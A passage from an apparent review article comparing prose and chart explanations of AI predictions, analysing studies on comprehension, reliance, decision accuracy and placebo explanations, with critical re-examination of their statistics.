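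Question 1 suits the stories especially well because it asks for a one-sentence summary, and GPT-4 was prompted to end every story with a summary. Respondents could match the answer options to the last paragraph, whereas those with a plot first had to put the coloured bars into words. A summary does help a loan officer who only needs the gist, but a one-line caption could have added one to the plot. An advantage on this question therefore doesn't show that story readers better understood how the model works.

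Question 2 seems closer to a test of understanding the model, but neither the plot nor a faithful story contains the answer, which is the problem Collaris and colleagues describe. Martens and colleagues took their correct answers from the model's behaviour. Respondents may have reached those answers through common sense, which is easier to apply when a story gives everyday reasons for each contribution. Common sense fails when a model has learned something odd, such as counting a "critical" credit history in an applicant's favour.

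The result for question 2 is also less certain than its $p$-value suggests. The tests were one-sided, so they checked only whether the stories did better. Their results match a calculation for two separate groups, although the same 68 people gave both sets of answers. A two-sided version of that calculation gives a $p$-value of about 0.06 for question 2, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A better test would pair each person's two answers, and its $p$-value could be above or below the threshold. The gap for question 1 is so large that the choice of test hardly matters.

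Another doubt is that each of the eight questions concerned a different applicant, so the story and the plot for question 1 explained different decisions, and one may have been easier to summarise. Collaris and colleagues dealt with this problem by swapping the two houses for half of their participants. The type of chart may matter too. Martens and colleagues showed the data scientists in their third survey a force plot. If the lay respondents saw the same type, the stories were compared with the chart that did worst in the housing study.

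But extra reading time probably explains very little. Respondents needed about a minute per question, so the extra 10.6 per cent with the stories was roughly six seconds. In the researchers' regression, a whole extra minute with a story was associated with only about 3.6 per cent more correct answers. They conclude that time spent on stories improves accuracy and time spent on plots does not, because only the first effect was statistically significant. But the two estimates are almost identical (0.00059 and 0.00061 per second), so the data provide no evidence that time spent on a plot helps less.

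On question 4, respondents agreed with the model 30 times out of 68 in each format. Martens and colleagues take this to mean that people can understand a model's reasons and still decide differently, which is plausible. Marusich and colleagues write that understanding in the survey tended to "greatly improve" while agreement did not change. "Greatly" fits question 1 but is too strong for the other two. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) treats comprehension surveys, like subjective ratings, as measures of an explanation's quality rather than its usefulness, and the unchanged agreement on question 4 supports that distinction.

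### Knowing what the numbers mean

A reader may find the largest number in an explanation without knowing what it measures. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could find such numbers and whether they understood them. The explanations were for QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, and the participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students.

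Everyone saw SHAP charts. They also saw a simpler attribution, called Occlusion-1, either as a chart or as a list of short statements. It resets one feature to a healthy baseline value, leaves the others as they are and records how far the predicted risk falls:

$$e_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with feature } i \text{ at its baseline})$$

One fictitious patient had a predicted risk of 31.9 per cent. The text version stated that difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.8 per cent, meaning that the same patient without that symptom would have a risk of about 1.1 per cent. Unlike SHAP values, the six numbers in this patient's explanation don't add up to the prediction. They sum to 108, more than three times the total risk, because several symptoms together raise the risk far more than each would alone.

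After each explanation, participants rated their understanding from 0 to 10, then had to choose the correct definition of the percentages from four options. The last two rows show the researchers' reported odds converted to approximate percentages.

| | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding, SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Perceived understanding, Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
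| Perceived understanding, Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 |
| Correct definition, SHAP | 32% | 24% |
| Correct definition, Occlusion-1 (chart and text) | 24% | 39% |

Members of the public felt that they understood the text better than the chart with the same numbers, while the medical students rated the two about equally. But when both groups had to choose the correct definition of the percentages, only the students' result for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The task was hard, even though a note above each explanation described what the percentages meant in nearly the same words as the correct option.

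Rago and colleagues combined the chart and text versions of Occlusion-1 when they scored the definitions, because they considered the format irrelevant to this task. The study therefore can't show whether people who felt better informed by the text also knew more, though it does show that people can feel informed when they lack the knowledge. Identifying the most important feature was much easier, and 72 per cent of the public and 86 per cent of the students got it right at least three times out of four.

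Preference and comprehension can also diverge in the opposite direction. According to Rago and colleagues' summary, *Visual, textual or hybrid* (Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert, 2021) found that lay users preferred visual explanations but misinterpreted them more often than textual ones. Text may therefore be the safer choice for lay readers, even when they would rather have a chart.

### Predicting what the model will do

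A stricter test asks people to predict the model's output for a new case, or for a familiar case with one input changed. An explanation has high *simulatability* if it helps them do so. For example, someone who has read the explanation of the loan decision might have to say what the model would predict for the same applicant with a steady job. No sentence in the narrative contains the answer, so the reader can't just match words. If $g_i$ is a person's guess about case $i$, the benefit of an explanation is the increase in correct guesses over $n$ cases:

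$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{number of } g_i = f(x_i) \text{ with the explanation}}{n} - \frac{\text{number of } g_i = f(x_i) \text{ without it}}{n}$$

The correct answer is the model's output $f(x_i)$, even when the model is wrong. Someone who correctly predicts that a biased model will reject a reliable applicant has understood the model. Cases in which the model errs are especially informative, because when the model is right, a person can often guess its output just by knowing the subject.

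*Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) used a version of this test to compare prose with a heatmap. The models being explained sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and news articles into four topics. The heatmap coloured each word of the text by a score for its contribution to the model's label. GPT-3.5 wrote the prose version from the same scores. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics guessed the model's label from the text and one explanation. The researchers removed the label and close synonyms from the prose so that it wouldn't give away the answer.

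| | Heatmap | GPT-3.5 prose |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, correct guesses | 90.8% | 94.1% |
| Film reviews where the model was wrong | 74.5% | 84.7% |
| News articles, correct guesses | 79.8% | 77.6% |
| News articles where the model was wrong | 70.2% | 64.5% |

The prose helped with film reviews but did slightly worse than the heatmap with news. Both differences were larger where the model was wrong. With only ten annotators, the exact figures matter less than the reversal between reviews and news. The annotators nonetheless rated the prose as more helpful for both reviews (5.80 against 4.73 on a seven-point scale) and news (5.63 against 5.26). Even for the news articles they guessed wrongly, they rated the prose as easier to understand (5.10 against 4.08).

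Feldhus and colleagues link the poorer result for news to the number of possible labels. An explanation of why an article counts as business has to rule out three other topics, whereas a film review has only one alternative label. The content of the prose may also have contributed, because GPT-3.5 added associations between words and topics in 90 per cent of the news explanations, compared with 47.5 per cent for reviews, and such associations can make a wrong topic sound reasonable. It also made outright mistakes, such as changing "good premise" to "bad premise" in one review.

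The researchers also tested sentences made from fixed templates, which named only the most important words. With these, people guessed 87.5 per cent of the labels correctly for film reviews and 79.5 per cent for news, no better than with the heatmap. Putting attribution scores into words was apparently not enough to improve their guesses. The gain for film reviews probably came from GPT-3.5's freedom to summarise and add context, which also allowed it to mislead.

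In another experiment, Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023) reported a larger advantage for written explanations, though these explanations were not derived from attribution scores. In *MaNtLE*, they trained a language model on about 200,000 artificial classification tasks. Given around ten cases and a classifier's predictions for them, the model generates a rule that fits, in the form "If fruit color is red, then apple". Twenty-three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk predicted the output of income classifiers before and after seeing an explanation.

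| Predictions after the explanation | MaNtLE | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 46% | 15% | 19% |
| Worse | 19% | 38% | 31% |

With LIME and Anchors, people's predictions got worse more often than they improved. MaNtLE had the opposite effect, but this doesn't show that prose works better than a chart, because the explanations also contain different information. MaNtLE describes a pattern across a group of cases, which is what people need to predict the next case, while LIME gives each feature's contribution to the prediction for a single case. Anchors also presents rules in words, and its results were much closer to LIME's, so wording alone is unlikely to explain MaNtLE's success. Changing what an explanation covers may help readers anticipate a model's behaviour more than rewriting it as prose.

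Some researchers have a language model make the guesses instead of people, which is cheaper but can't show what a human reader would learn.

### Questions that suit prose and questions that suit charts

Prose has its clearest advantage when people need to repeat the main reasons for a decision. The narrator has already chosen the important features and put them in order, so a bank employee could pass the explanation on to an applicant. The strongest evidence is question 1 of the XAIstories survey, but there the benefit of prose is hard to separate from the benefit of a ready-made summary. Comparing prose with a plot that has a one-sentence caption would be a fairer test.

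A bar chart is usually enough for finding the most important feature. In the cancer study, people also found it in a list of statements. None of these experiments suggests that a longer narrative would help.

Charts are better for comparing sizes, provided that they print the numbers. In the loan example, unemployment and low savings together raised the risk slightly more than the overdraft did (0.19 against 0.18). Readers could not learn this from a narrative in which unemployment "also" raised the risk, "as did low savings", and they could hardly tell from bars without numbers. Words for degree can also be hard to interpret. In a pilot study, Menon and colleagues found that workers had difficulty with expressions of likelihood in the rules, so the researchers replaced these with numerical confidence values. A narrative can include figures as well, but readers then have to pick them out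 of the sentences and compare them without a common scale.

SHAP values alone cannot show what would happen if an input changed, whether they are presented in a bar chart or a narrative, although people readily assume that they can. One solution is to run the model on the changed input and show the result. In *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022), Le and colleagues did this for a model's confidence in its prediction. For example, they told participants that the model would be much less confident if a person were divorced instead of married. They presented such changes in a table or a graph. According to *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024), which calls the table version textual, the graph improved people's performance slightly more. The graph may be easier to use because it shows how confidence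 changes across a range of values, which would take many sentences to describe.

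## Whether people make better decisions

People can understand a prediction better without acting on it differently. In the XAIstories survey, people understood loan assessments better from stories than from plots, but agreed with the model equally often. Agreement is a poor measure of decision quality, so other experiments compare people's decisions with the correct answers.

### How reliance can rise while accuracy stays put

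Suppose a model predicts correctly for 70 per cent of loan applicants, and loan officers see each prediction before they approve or refuse the loan. The invented figures below compare officers who see only the prediction with officers who also read a narrative explanation.

| | Prediction only | With narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the model when it is right | 85% | 90% |
| Follow the model when it is wrong | 50% | 62% |
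| Reliance (all cases) | 74.5% | 81.6% |
| Correct decisions | 74.5% | 74.4% |

Out of 1,000 applications, the model is right about 700 and wrong about 300. Officers with the narrative follow 35 more of the right predictions, which gives 35 more correct decisions. They also follow 36 more of the wrong ones, which cancels the gain.

More generally, let $q$ be the share of predictions that are right, $a$ the share of right predictions that people follow, and $b$ the share of wrong predictions that they follow. Then:

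$$\text{reliance} = qa + (1-q)b, \qquad \text{accuracy} = qa + (1-q)(1-b)$$

The term $(1-q)(1-b)$ counts the wrong predictions that people reject. With only two options, rejecting a wrong prediction means choosing the right answer. A new display therefore changes accuracy by:

$$\Delta\,\text{accuracy} = q\,\Delta a - (1-q)\,\Delta b$$

With $q = 0.7$, accuracy stays the same if $b$ rises 2.33 times as much as $a$. If both rise equally, accuracy improves. A 10-point rise in each, for example, adds $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 10 = 4$ points. So officers can make more correct decisions just by agreeing more often with a fairly good model, without getting any better at spotting its mistakes. Researchers have to report $a$ and $b$ separately to show whether officers got better at spotting mistakes or just agreed more often.

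Agreeing with the model more often helps only up to a point. An officer who always follows this model is right 70 per cent of the time, which is worse than either group in the table. People who already outperform a model tend to follow most of its correct predictions, so if they rely on it more, they mainly follow more of its wrong ones.

### Neutral, persuasive and propagandistic narratives

Marusich and colleagues tested whether narratives improve decisions and whether persuasive ones make them worse. They recruited 320 people on Prolific. Half judged whether a student would pass a class, and half judged whether a person earned more than $108,000 a year. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

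Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 70 per cent of cases. A quarter of the participants saw nothing else. The others also read one of three explanations by GPT-4o. It wrote one with no style specified, one after a request for "a persuasive style", and one after a request for "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". The text appeared word by word to discourage people from skipping it.

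In one example, GPT-4o predicted a high income for a 28-year-old manager who worked only 28 hours a week. The neutral explanation suggested that bonuses and stock options could make up for the short hours. The persuasive one suggested that the short hours might reflect a high hourly wage, and the propagandistic one called them "a strategic choice". All three, including the neutral one, which had no instruction to persuade, explained away the fact that least fitted the prediction.

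Before collecting data, Marusich and colleagues hypothesized that more persuasive text would lower accuracy and raise reliance. The results supported neither hypothesis. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four groups ($p = 0.44$). Reliance did differ, but only people who read the neutral narrative followed GPT-4o significantly more often than people who saw the prediction alone ($p = 0.03$). The increase with the mildly persuasive text was less certain ($p < 0.09$), and reliance seemed to fall back with the propagandistic text, perhaps because readers found it unconvincing.

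The researchers then checked whether the extra reliance was on right or wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed right predictions clearly more often than wrong ones. In the groups with explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, so the gap between the two narrowed. This would explain why accuracy didn't improve. But the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so another experiment needs to confirm the result.

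Two other exploratory results count against persuasive text. Readers of the propagandistic version took longer to decide, even though timing began only after the whole text had appeared. About 23 per cent of people given either persuasive version were more accurate than GPT-4o, compared with about 31 per cent of the others, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The experiment can't show whether prose or charts work better, because no group saw a chart. GPT-4o also explained its own prediction directly from the facts about each person, without SHAP values or any other attribution, so its explanation could include only the reasons that supported its answer. A model that narrates an attribution is more constrained, because its input includes the features that pushed the prediction the other way. Readers might rely less blindly on such a narrative, but this experiment did not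 test that.

### Adding conversation or prose to a visual explanation

Some designers let users question the model in a chat instead of giving them a fixed text. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared such chats with a dashboard of explanations. The 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with a prediction from a model that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group got no explanation. A second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including a SHAP chart and a tool for changing the applicant's details. Two groups got the same explanations through a scripted chat with buttons and menus, and for one of these groups, the chat also referred to the features each person had named as important. The last group could type questions to a chatbot based on GPT-4.

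In the study by He and colleagues, none of the differences in understanding or trust between the dashboard and the scripted chats was statistically significant, so the tests don't support the summary's claim that the chat improved both. The only reliable difference in measured understanding was that users of the GPT-4 chatbot were worse than all the other groups with explanations at naming the features that SHAP ranked highest.

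Every group with explanations relied on the model more than the group without them. Reliance rose from 74 per cent to between 85 and 89 per cent, while accuracy stayed between 62 and 67 per cent, with no significant difference between groups. If the model was right about exactly seven of the ten applicants, the formulas above can be turned round to estimate how often each group followed right and wrong predictions. For the GPT-4 group, reliance was 0.89 and accuracy 0.63:

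$$b = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.89 - 0.63}{2 \times 0.3} \approx 0.93$$

The same calculation for all five groups gives:

| | Follow when right | Follow when wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 76% | 70% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 90% | 87% | 67% |
| Scripted chat about the user's own criteria | 85% | 85% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chat | 87% | 93% | 63% |

People with the GPT-4 chatbot apparently followed wrong predictions slightly more often than right ones. These estimates come from rounded averages, but they are consistent with He and colleagues' own measure of over-reliance, which covers cases in which a person's first answer was right and the model was wrong. In those cases, people kept their right answer 57 per cent of the time without explanations, 29 per cent with the dashboard and 11 per cent with the GPT-4 chatbot. Each person saw few such cases,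 so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between the dashboard and the chatbot was statistically significant.

Chatbot users also spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for dashboard users and 22 for people who saw only the prediction. He and colleagues suspect an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people who have explored an explanation believe they understand the model better than they do. The dashboard affected reliance nearly as much as the chats did, so prose can't be the only cause. The scripted chats also displayed the dashboard's charts, so the study compares ways to reach an explanation more than it compares prose with charts.

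*Do Language Models Help or Harm?* (Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues, 2026) tests added prose more directly. Participants identified dog breeds with help from an image classifier. Sometimes they saw only a heatmap of the parts of the photo that had influenced the classifier, and sometimes they also read a narrative by GPT-4o. The narrative made people more confident, especially when the classifier was right, but it did not improve their accuracy overall. It also made them more likely to accept wrong predictions. Because everyone saw the heatmap, the results show the effect of adding prose to a visual explanation, and they do not support the idea that showing both formats is the safe choice.

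### More correct decisions about used cars

Another experiment had a more favourable result. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All had bought or evaluated used cars before, but none was a professional dealer or appraiser. Each person judged 16 listings with photographs, technical details and advice from GPT-5.1, which was correct for 75 per cent of the cars in the pool. Three car experts decided the correct answers. Half the participants also read a short written explanation of the advice.

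The explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 per cent. That is a gain of about three percentage points, from roughly 62 to 65 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00 to 1.33, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice as large. The formula for the change in accuracy shows where the gain came from:

| | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
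|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the advice when it is right | 69.9% | 74.6% | +4.7 points |
| Follow the advice when it is wrong | 60.0% | 62.3% | +2.3 points |

$$0.75 \times 4.7 - 0.25 \times 2.3 \approx 2.9 \text{ points}$$

Only the increase in agreement with right advice was statistically significant, but Mishra and colleagues found no reliable difference between that increase and the one for wrong advice ($p \approx 0.4$). The results therefore don't show that the explanations helped people recognise good advice. The data fit a simpler account, in which people with an explanation agreed with GPT-5.1 more often whether it was right or wrong.

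Agreeing with GPT-5.1 more often helped participants because they were worse at the task than it was. The best group got 66.9 per cent of decisions right, while always following the advice would have got about 75 per cent right. People rejected the advice in 30.5 per cent of decisions, and about two-thirds of those rejections were mistakes. The same text might not help expert car buyers, or might make their decisions worse.

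Mishra and colleagues call a correct final decision "appropriate reliance", which makes the gain sound like better judgement. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, object to this kind of usage because someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will do well but is merely complying with it. They reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people could separate good advice from bad. Interventions such as explanations improved this ability in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

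The same experiment also shows that a display with hardly any words can persuade people. Some participants saw two extra verdicts from GPT-5.1, one based only on the photographs and one only on the technical details. When the two verdicts agreed, people followed right advice more often (80.0 per cent, up from 70.8) but also followed wrong advice more often (75.0 per cent, up from 62.5). Agreement was no evidence of accuracy, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right equally often whether the verdicts agreed or differed. When the verdicts differed, showing them had almost no effect.

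### Logic problems and visual puzzles

The strongest evidence that prose can improve decisions comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 80 university students were given ten multiple-choice logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. All the students saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six right and four wrong. One group saw only the answers, and the others also saw ChatGPT-5's explanation, a human expert's explanation, or the probability that ChatGPT-5 gave to each option.

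| | Answer only | With probabilities | With expert's text | With ChatGPT-5's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree when the AI is right | 62.5% | 55.0% | 68.3% | 89.2% |
| Find the right answer when the AI is wrong | 27.5% | 35.0% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Accuracy | 48.5% | 47.0% | 55.5% | 72.5% |

The second row counts only students who rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one, because with several options they could reject it and still be wrong. Students given ChatGPT-5's explanations did better in both rows. They were also the only group to score above 60 per cent, the accuracy they would have reached by always agreeing with the AI, so more agreement alone can't explain their results. They were significantly more accurate than each of the other groups, but they still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

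Each group had only 20 students, all with backgrounds in science or engineering. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, which is probably a copying mistake. The improvement in accuracy is large enough to take seriously, but the evidence that students got better at correcting errors is weaker.

Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit with visual puzzles. Each puzzle was a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the solver had to work out the pattern. In one study, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, either written or as a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when they saw the answer and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81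 after the explanation.

A second study used separate groups of 20 people and an AI that was right about six of ten puzzles. People without AI got 24.6 per cent right. Those with the AI's answer got between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent right, with no significant difference between a bare answer, a written explanation, a heatmap and a list of probabilities. On the puzzles that the AI got wrong, people who read the written explanation found the right answer 16.2 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent for people who saw probabilities. The difference across the groups fell just short of significance ($p = 0.055$), but these results give no reason to expect prose to help people catch errors in such puzzles.

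### Checking the text against the problem

One likely reason the text helped with logic problems and not with the other tasks is that readers could check it. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so when an explanation claims that one statement follows from another, a careful reader can use the question to check whether it does. A bad argument for a wrong answer may even show the reader where the AI went wrong.

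Loan applications are different because an officer can confirm that the applicant's account is overdrawn, but not that the applicant will fail to repay. The same goes for predictions about whether a student will pass or whether a manager earns more than $108,000. The explanation gives sensible reasons for the prediction, but equally sensible reasons might exist for the opposite one. Mishra and colleagues make a similar argument about their used-car study, drawing on earlier work by Fok and Weld. They suggest that the explanations described how GPT-5.1 reached its verdict without adding any evidence about the car. A narrative based on SHAP values has the same limit, since it can be perfectly faithful to the model even when the prediction is wrong.

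Seeing the evidence may not be enough to check an explanation, though. Participants in Naiseh and colleagues' study could look at the dog while they read about it, but someone who doesn't know which features distinguish two similar breeds can't judge whether the narrative mentions the right ones. In the visual puzzles, readers could in principle compare every sentence with the shapes. But Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning words back into spatial patterns takes too much mental effort, whereas logic questions and their explanations are both verbal.

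Some evidence conflicts with the simple rule of using words for verbal problems and pictures for visual ones. In *Graphionale*, graphs helped people with verbal problems but made their judgement worse on visual puzzles. In the logic study, the explanations written by experts and by ChatGPT-5 were both verbal, but the experts' explanations helped much less.

The quality of the explanations may have contributed too. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the explanations for the visual puzzles. It had trouble counting shapes, so the researchers added the counts to some of its prompts. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the logic and puzzle studies differed in task, model and text. An experiment could test whether checking matters by keeping the task and explanation the same and giving only half the readers the information they need to verify the explanation.

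### Written summaries without a recommendation

Prose led to better decisions than graphs in an older study where readers had no AI prediction to follow. Monitors in neonatal intensive care record a baby's heart rate, temperature, blood oxygen and other measurements, which staff usually see as lines on a screen. In *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data*, Law, Freer and colleagues (2005) gave 40 doctors and nurses such records and asked them to choose suitable actions from a list of 18. Half the cases appeared as graphs and half as written summaries by two human experts. Staff chose more of the appropriate actions with the summaries and took no longer, but most said they preferred the graphs.

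A follow-up by van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008), in *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words*, added summaries from a computer program called BT-45. They tested 35 staff on 24 cases and scored each answer as:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{appropriate actions chosen}}{\text{all appropriate actions}} - \frac{\text{inappropriate actions chosen}}{\text{all inappropriate actions}}$$

Someone who chose one of two appropriate actions and two of 13 inappropriate ones would score $0.50 - 0.15 = 0.35$. The average score was 0.39 with the experts' summaries, 0.33 with graphs and 0.34 with BT-45's summaries. Only the experts' summaries were reliably better than the graphs. *Association of Data Integration Technologies With Intensive Care Clinician Performance*, a later review of displays for intensive care, also concludes that computer-written summaries had not improved decisions compared with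 graphs of data over time.

The experts had left out misleading readings, such as a measurement that drops to zero because a probe has come off the baby. A graph without those readings might have helped as well. But BT-45 also looked for such errors, so leaving them out probably doesn't fully explain the experts' advantage. According to van der Meulen and colleagues, the experts' summaries were longer, told a more coherent story and grouped related measurements together. Reiter, Gatt and colleagues, in *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*, likewise trace many of BT-45's problems to weak storytelling. Current language models write far more coherently than BT-45, so these results may underestimate what computer-written text can now do.

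The experts described what had happened to the baby, deliberately avoiding medical interpretation, and left the staff to decide what to do. The text therefore had no conclusion that readers could accept too easily. A narrative about a loan prediction, by contrast, starts from the model's conclusion and gives reasons for it. So the success of the neonatal summaries is better evidence for describing a case in words than for explaining a prediction in words.

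Gkatzia, Lemon and Rieser (2016) found a similar result with weather forecasts in *Natural Language Generation enhances human decision-making with uncertain information*. In an online game, 442 people chose which of two places to send an ice-cream seller to, after seeing the chances of rain and the likely temperatures as graphs, as computer-written text or as both. For a 30 per cent chance of rain, one version of the text called rain "possible - less likely than not", while another only forecast mainly dry weather with sunny spells. Players scored similarly with either version.

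| | Average score | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 81.2 | 78.5% |
| Text | 101.3 | 66.0% |
| Both | 117.5 | 83.7% |

Players with text alone scored higher than players with graphs but felt less confident. Staff in the neonatal study also did better with the format most of them liked less. With AI explanations, by contrast, people usually prefer prose and feel more confident with it but don't make better decisions.

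The weather scores are only a rough measure of good decisions. They depended partly on how confident players said they were, and partly on luck, because the game used the forecast probabilities to decide at random whether it rained. Gkatzia and colleagues report that combining text with graphs led to significantly higher scores than graphs alone ($p = 0.03$), but they don't report a significance test for text alone across all players. Most of the improvement came from women, who averaged 60.8 with graphs and 113.9 with text, while men scored about the same with every format. *Data-to-Text Generation Improves Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a journal version of the study, repeats the favourable conclusion.

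## Whether any text would raise confidence: placebo explanations

If prose makes people more confident without improving their decisions, the confidence may not come from its content. Truss and colleagues' participants felt they understood the models better, although most are very unlikely to have read all the added text. Researchers can test this as in a drug trial, by giving one group no text, another the real explanation, and a third a *placebo explanation*, which looks like an explanation but contains nothing relevant to the case. For the loan applicant, it might read: "The risk is 60 per cent because the model has considered all the details in the application."

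Let $N$, $P$ and $R$ be the average confidence with no text, the placebo and the real explanation. The effect of the real explanation then splits into two parts:

$$R - N = \underbrace{(P - N)}_{\text{having any text}} + \underbrace{(R - P)}_{\text{having relevant text}}$$

If confidence averages 3.5 without text, 3.9 with the placebo and 4.0 with the real explanation, 0.4 of the 0.5-point gain comes from having any text. This inference holds only if the placebo is uninformative, which is hard to ensure.

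### From a copying machine to a diet app

The idea goes back to a field experiment that Langer, Blank and Chanowitz describe in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978). An experimenter asked 120 people at a university copying machine for permission to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person.

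| Agreed to the request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Big favour | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was big. Langer and colleagues concluded that people start paying attention to the reason once agreeing takes some effort. A loan decision seems closer to the big favour because it can cost a bank a lot of money.

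In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) points out that across both kinds of favour, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5 to 50 per cent, with a standard error of about 11 points. This famous effect amounts to five people and could easily be due to chance. Gelman also quotes the abstract of a 1985 paper by Folkes, whose variations on the experiment did not reproduce the result. In one of them, people agreed less often when the asker said they didn't want to wait than when they said they felt sick, so people were evidently paying attention to the reason.

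Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested placebo explanations in a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people with an IT background planned meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten saw no explanations. Ten saw placebos, such as the statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw information about calories and nutritional values, and how certain the system was.

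Median trust ratings were the same with placebo and real explanations on four of the five trust questions, and mostly lower without explanations. On the most direct question, whether people trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, the medians were 3 without explanations, 4 with placebos and 5 with real explanations. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, compared with four people in each of the other groups. With ten people per group, a split of none against four would occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time.

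The placebo also contained a reason to follow the recommendation. It told people that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation", and the four who then chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may simply have acted on what they read. Eiband and colleagues present their results as a tendency in a small sample. Their most useful proposal is that later studies compare explanations with a placebo as well as with no explanation.

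### Placebos in chess and pension planning

Two larger experiments followed this advice. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught chess tactics to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. When someone made a wrong move in a practice puzzle, an AI assistant recommended the right one. The placebo explanation was "This move is the most advantageous". The useful explanation named the tactic, such as a pawn attacking the king and a rook at once. People then solved test puzzles without help. The score for each puzzle was

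$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves} \times \text{seconds}}}$$

so someone who needed the minimum of two moves and took 30 seconds scored 0.129.

The second experiment, reported in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), had 189 participants from Prolific, 63 in each group. They chose the ages at which imaginary Americans should start drawing Social Security, the state pension. In one placebo explanation, they read that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits for the person. The useful version added that people with a long lifespan should file later because their monthly payments will be higher.

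| | No explanation | Placebo | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess score, practice | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Chess score, test | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Pension error in years, practice | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Pension error in years, test | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In both tests, people who had read useful explanations did significantly better than those who had read placebos ($p = 0.024$ for chess and $p = 0.0025$ for pensions). Their advantage over people without explanations was less certain. The chess result also depends on the researchers' decision to discard 163 of 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes.

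People's satisfaction reflected these differences poorly. In the chess study, none of the three ratings differed significantly between the groups. Shymanski and colleagues say that people in the pension study found placebo and useful explanations equally satisfying, but they showed this for only one of three ratings. A non-significant difference does not show that two groups are equal, because a small sample can miss a real difference. To show equality, researchers have to choose a margin and show that the difference lies within it. Shymanski and colleagues used a margin of half a point on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction with the AI agent just passed ($p = 0.048$). For satisfaction with the practice session and the perceived helpfulness of the explanations, the results established neither a difference nor equality.

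In both experiments, people given placebo explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than people given no explanation, although the researchers had predicted that they would be. Shymanski and colleagues nonetheless write in the abstract of the chess paper that most explanations will increase satisfaction whatever their quality. They suggest that the interface, which blurred the screen to draw attention to each explanation, may have annoyed people. In both experiments, researchers had written the explanations to teach a skill, not to describe why a model made one prediction.

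### When extra text has no effect or lowers trust

Other experiments with people give little support to the idea that any explanation raises trust, whatever its content. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), adding an explanation did not raise self-reported trust in any condition, and it lowered trust in the most accurate classifier. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave a "bogus" explanation (one that sounds plausible but doesn't reflect how the system works) than when it gave none. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

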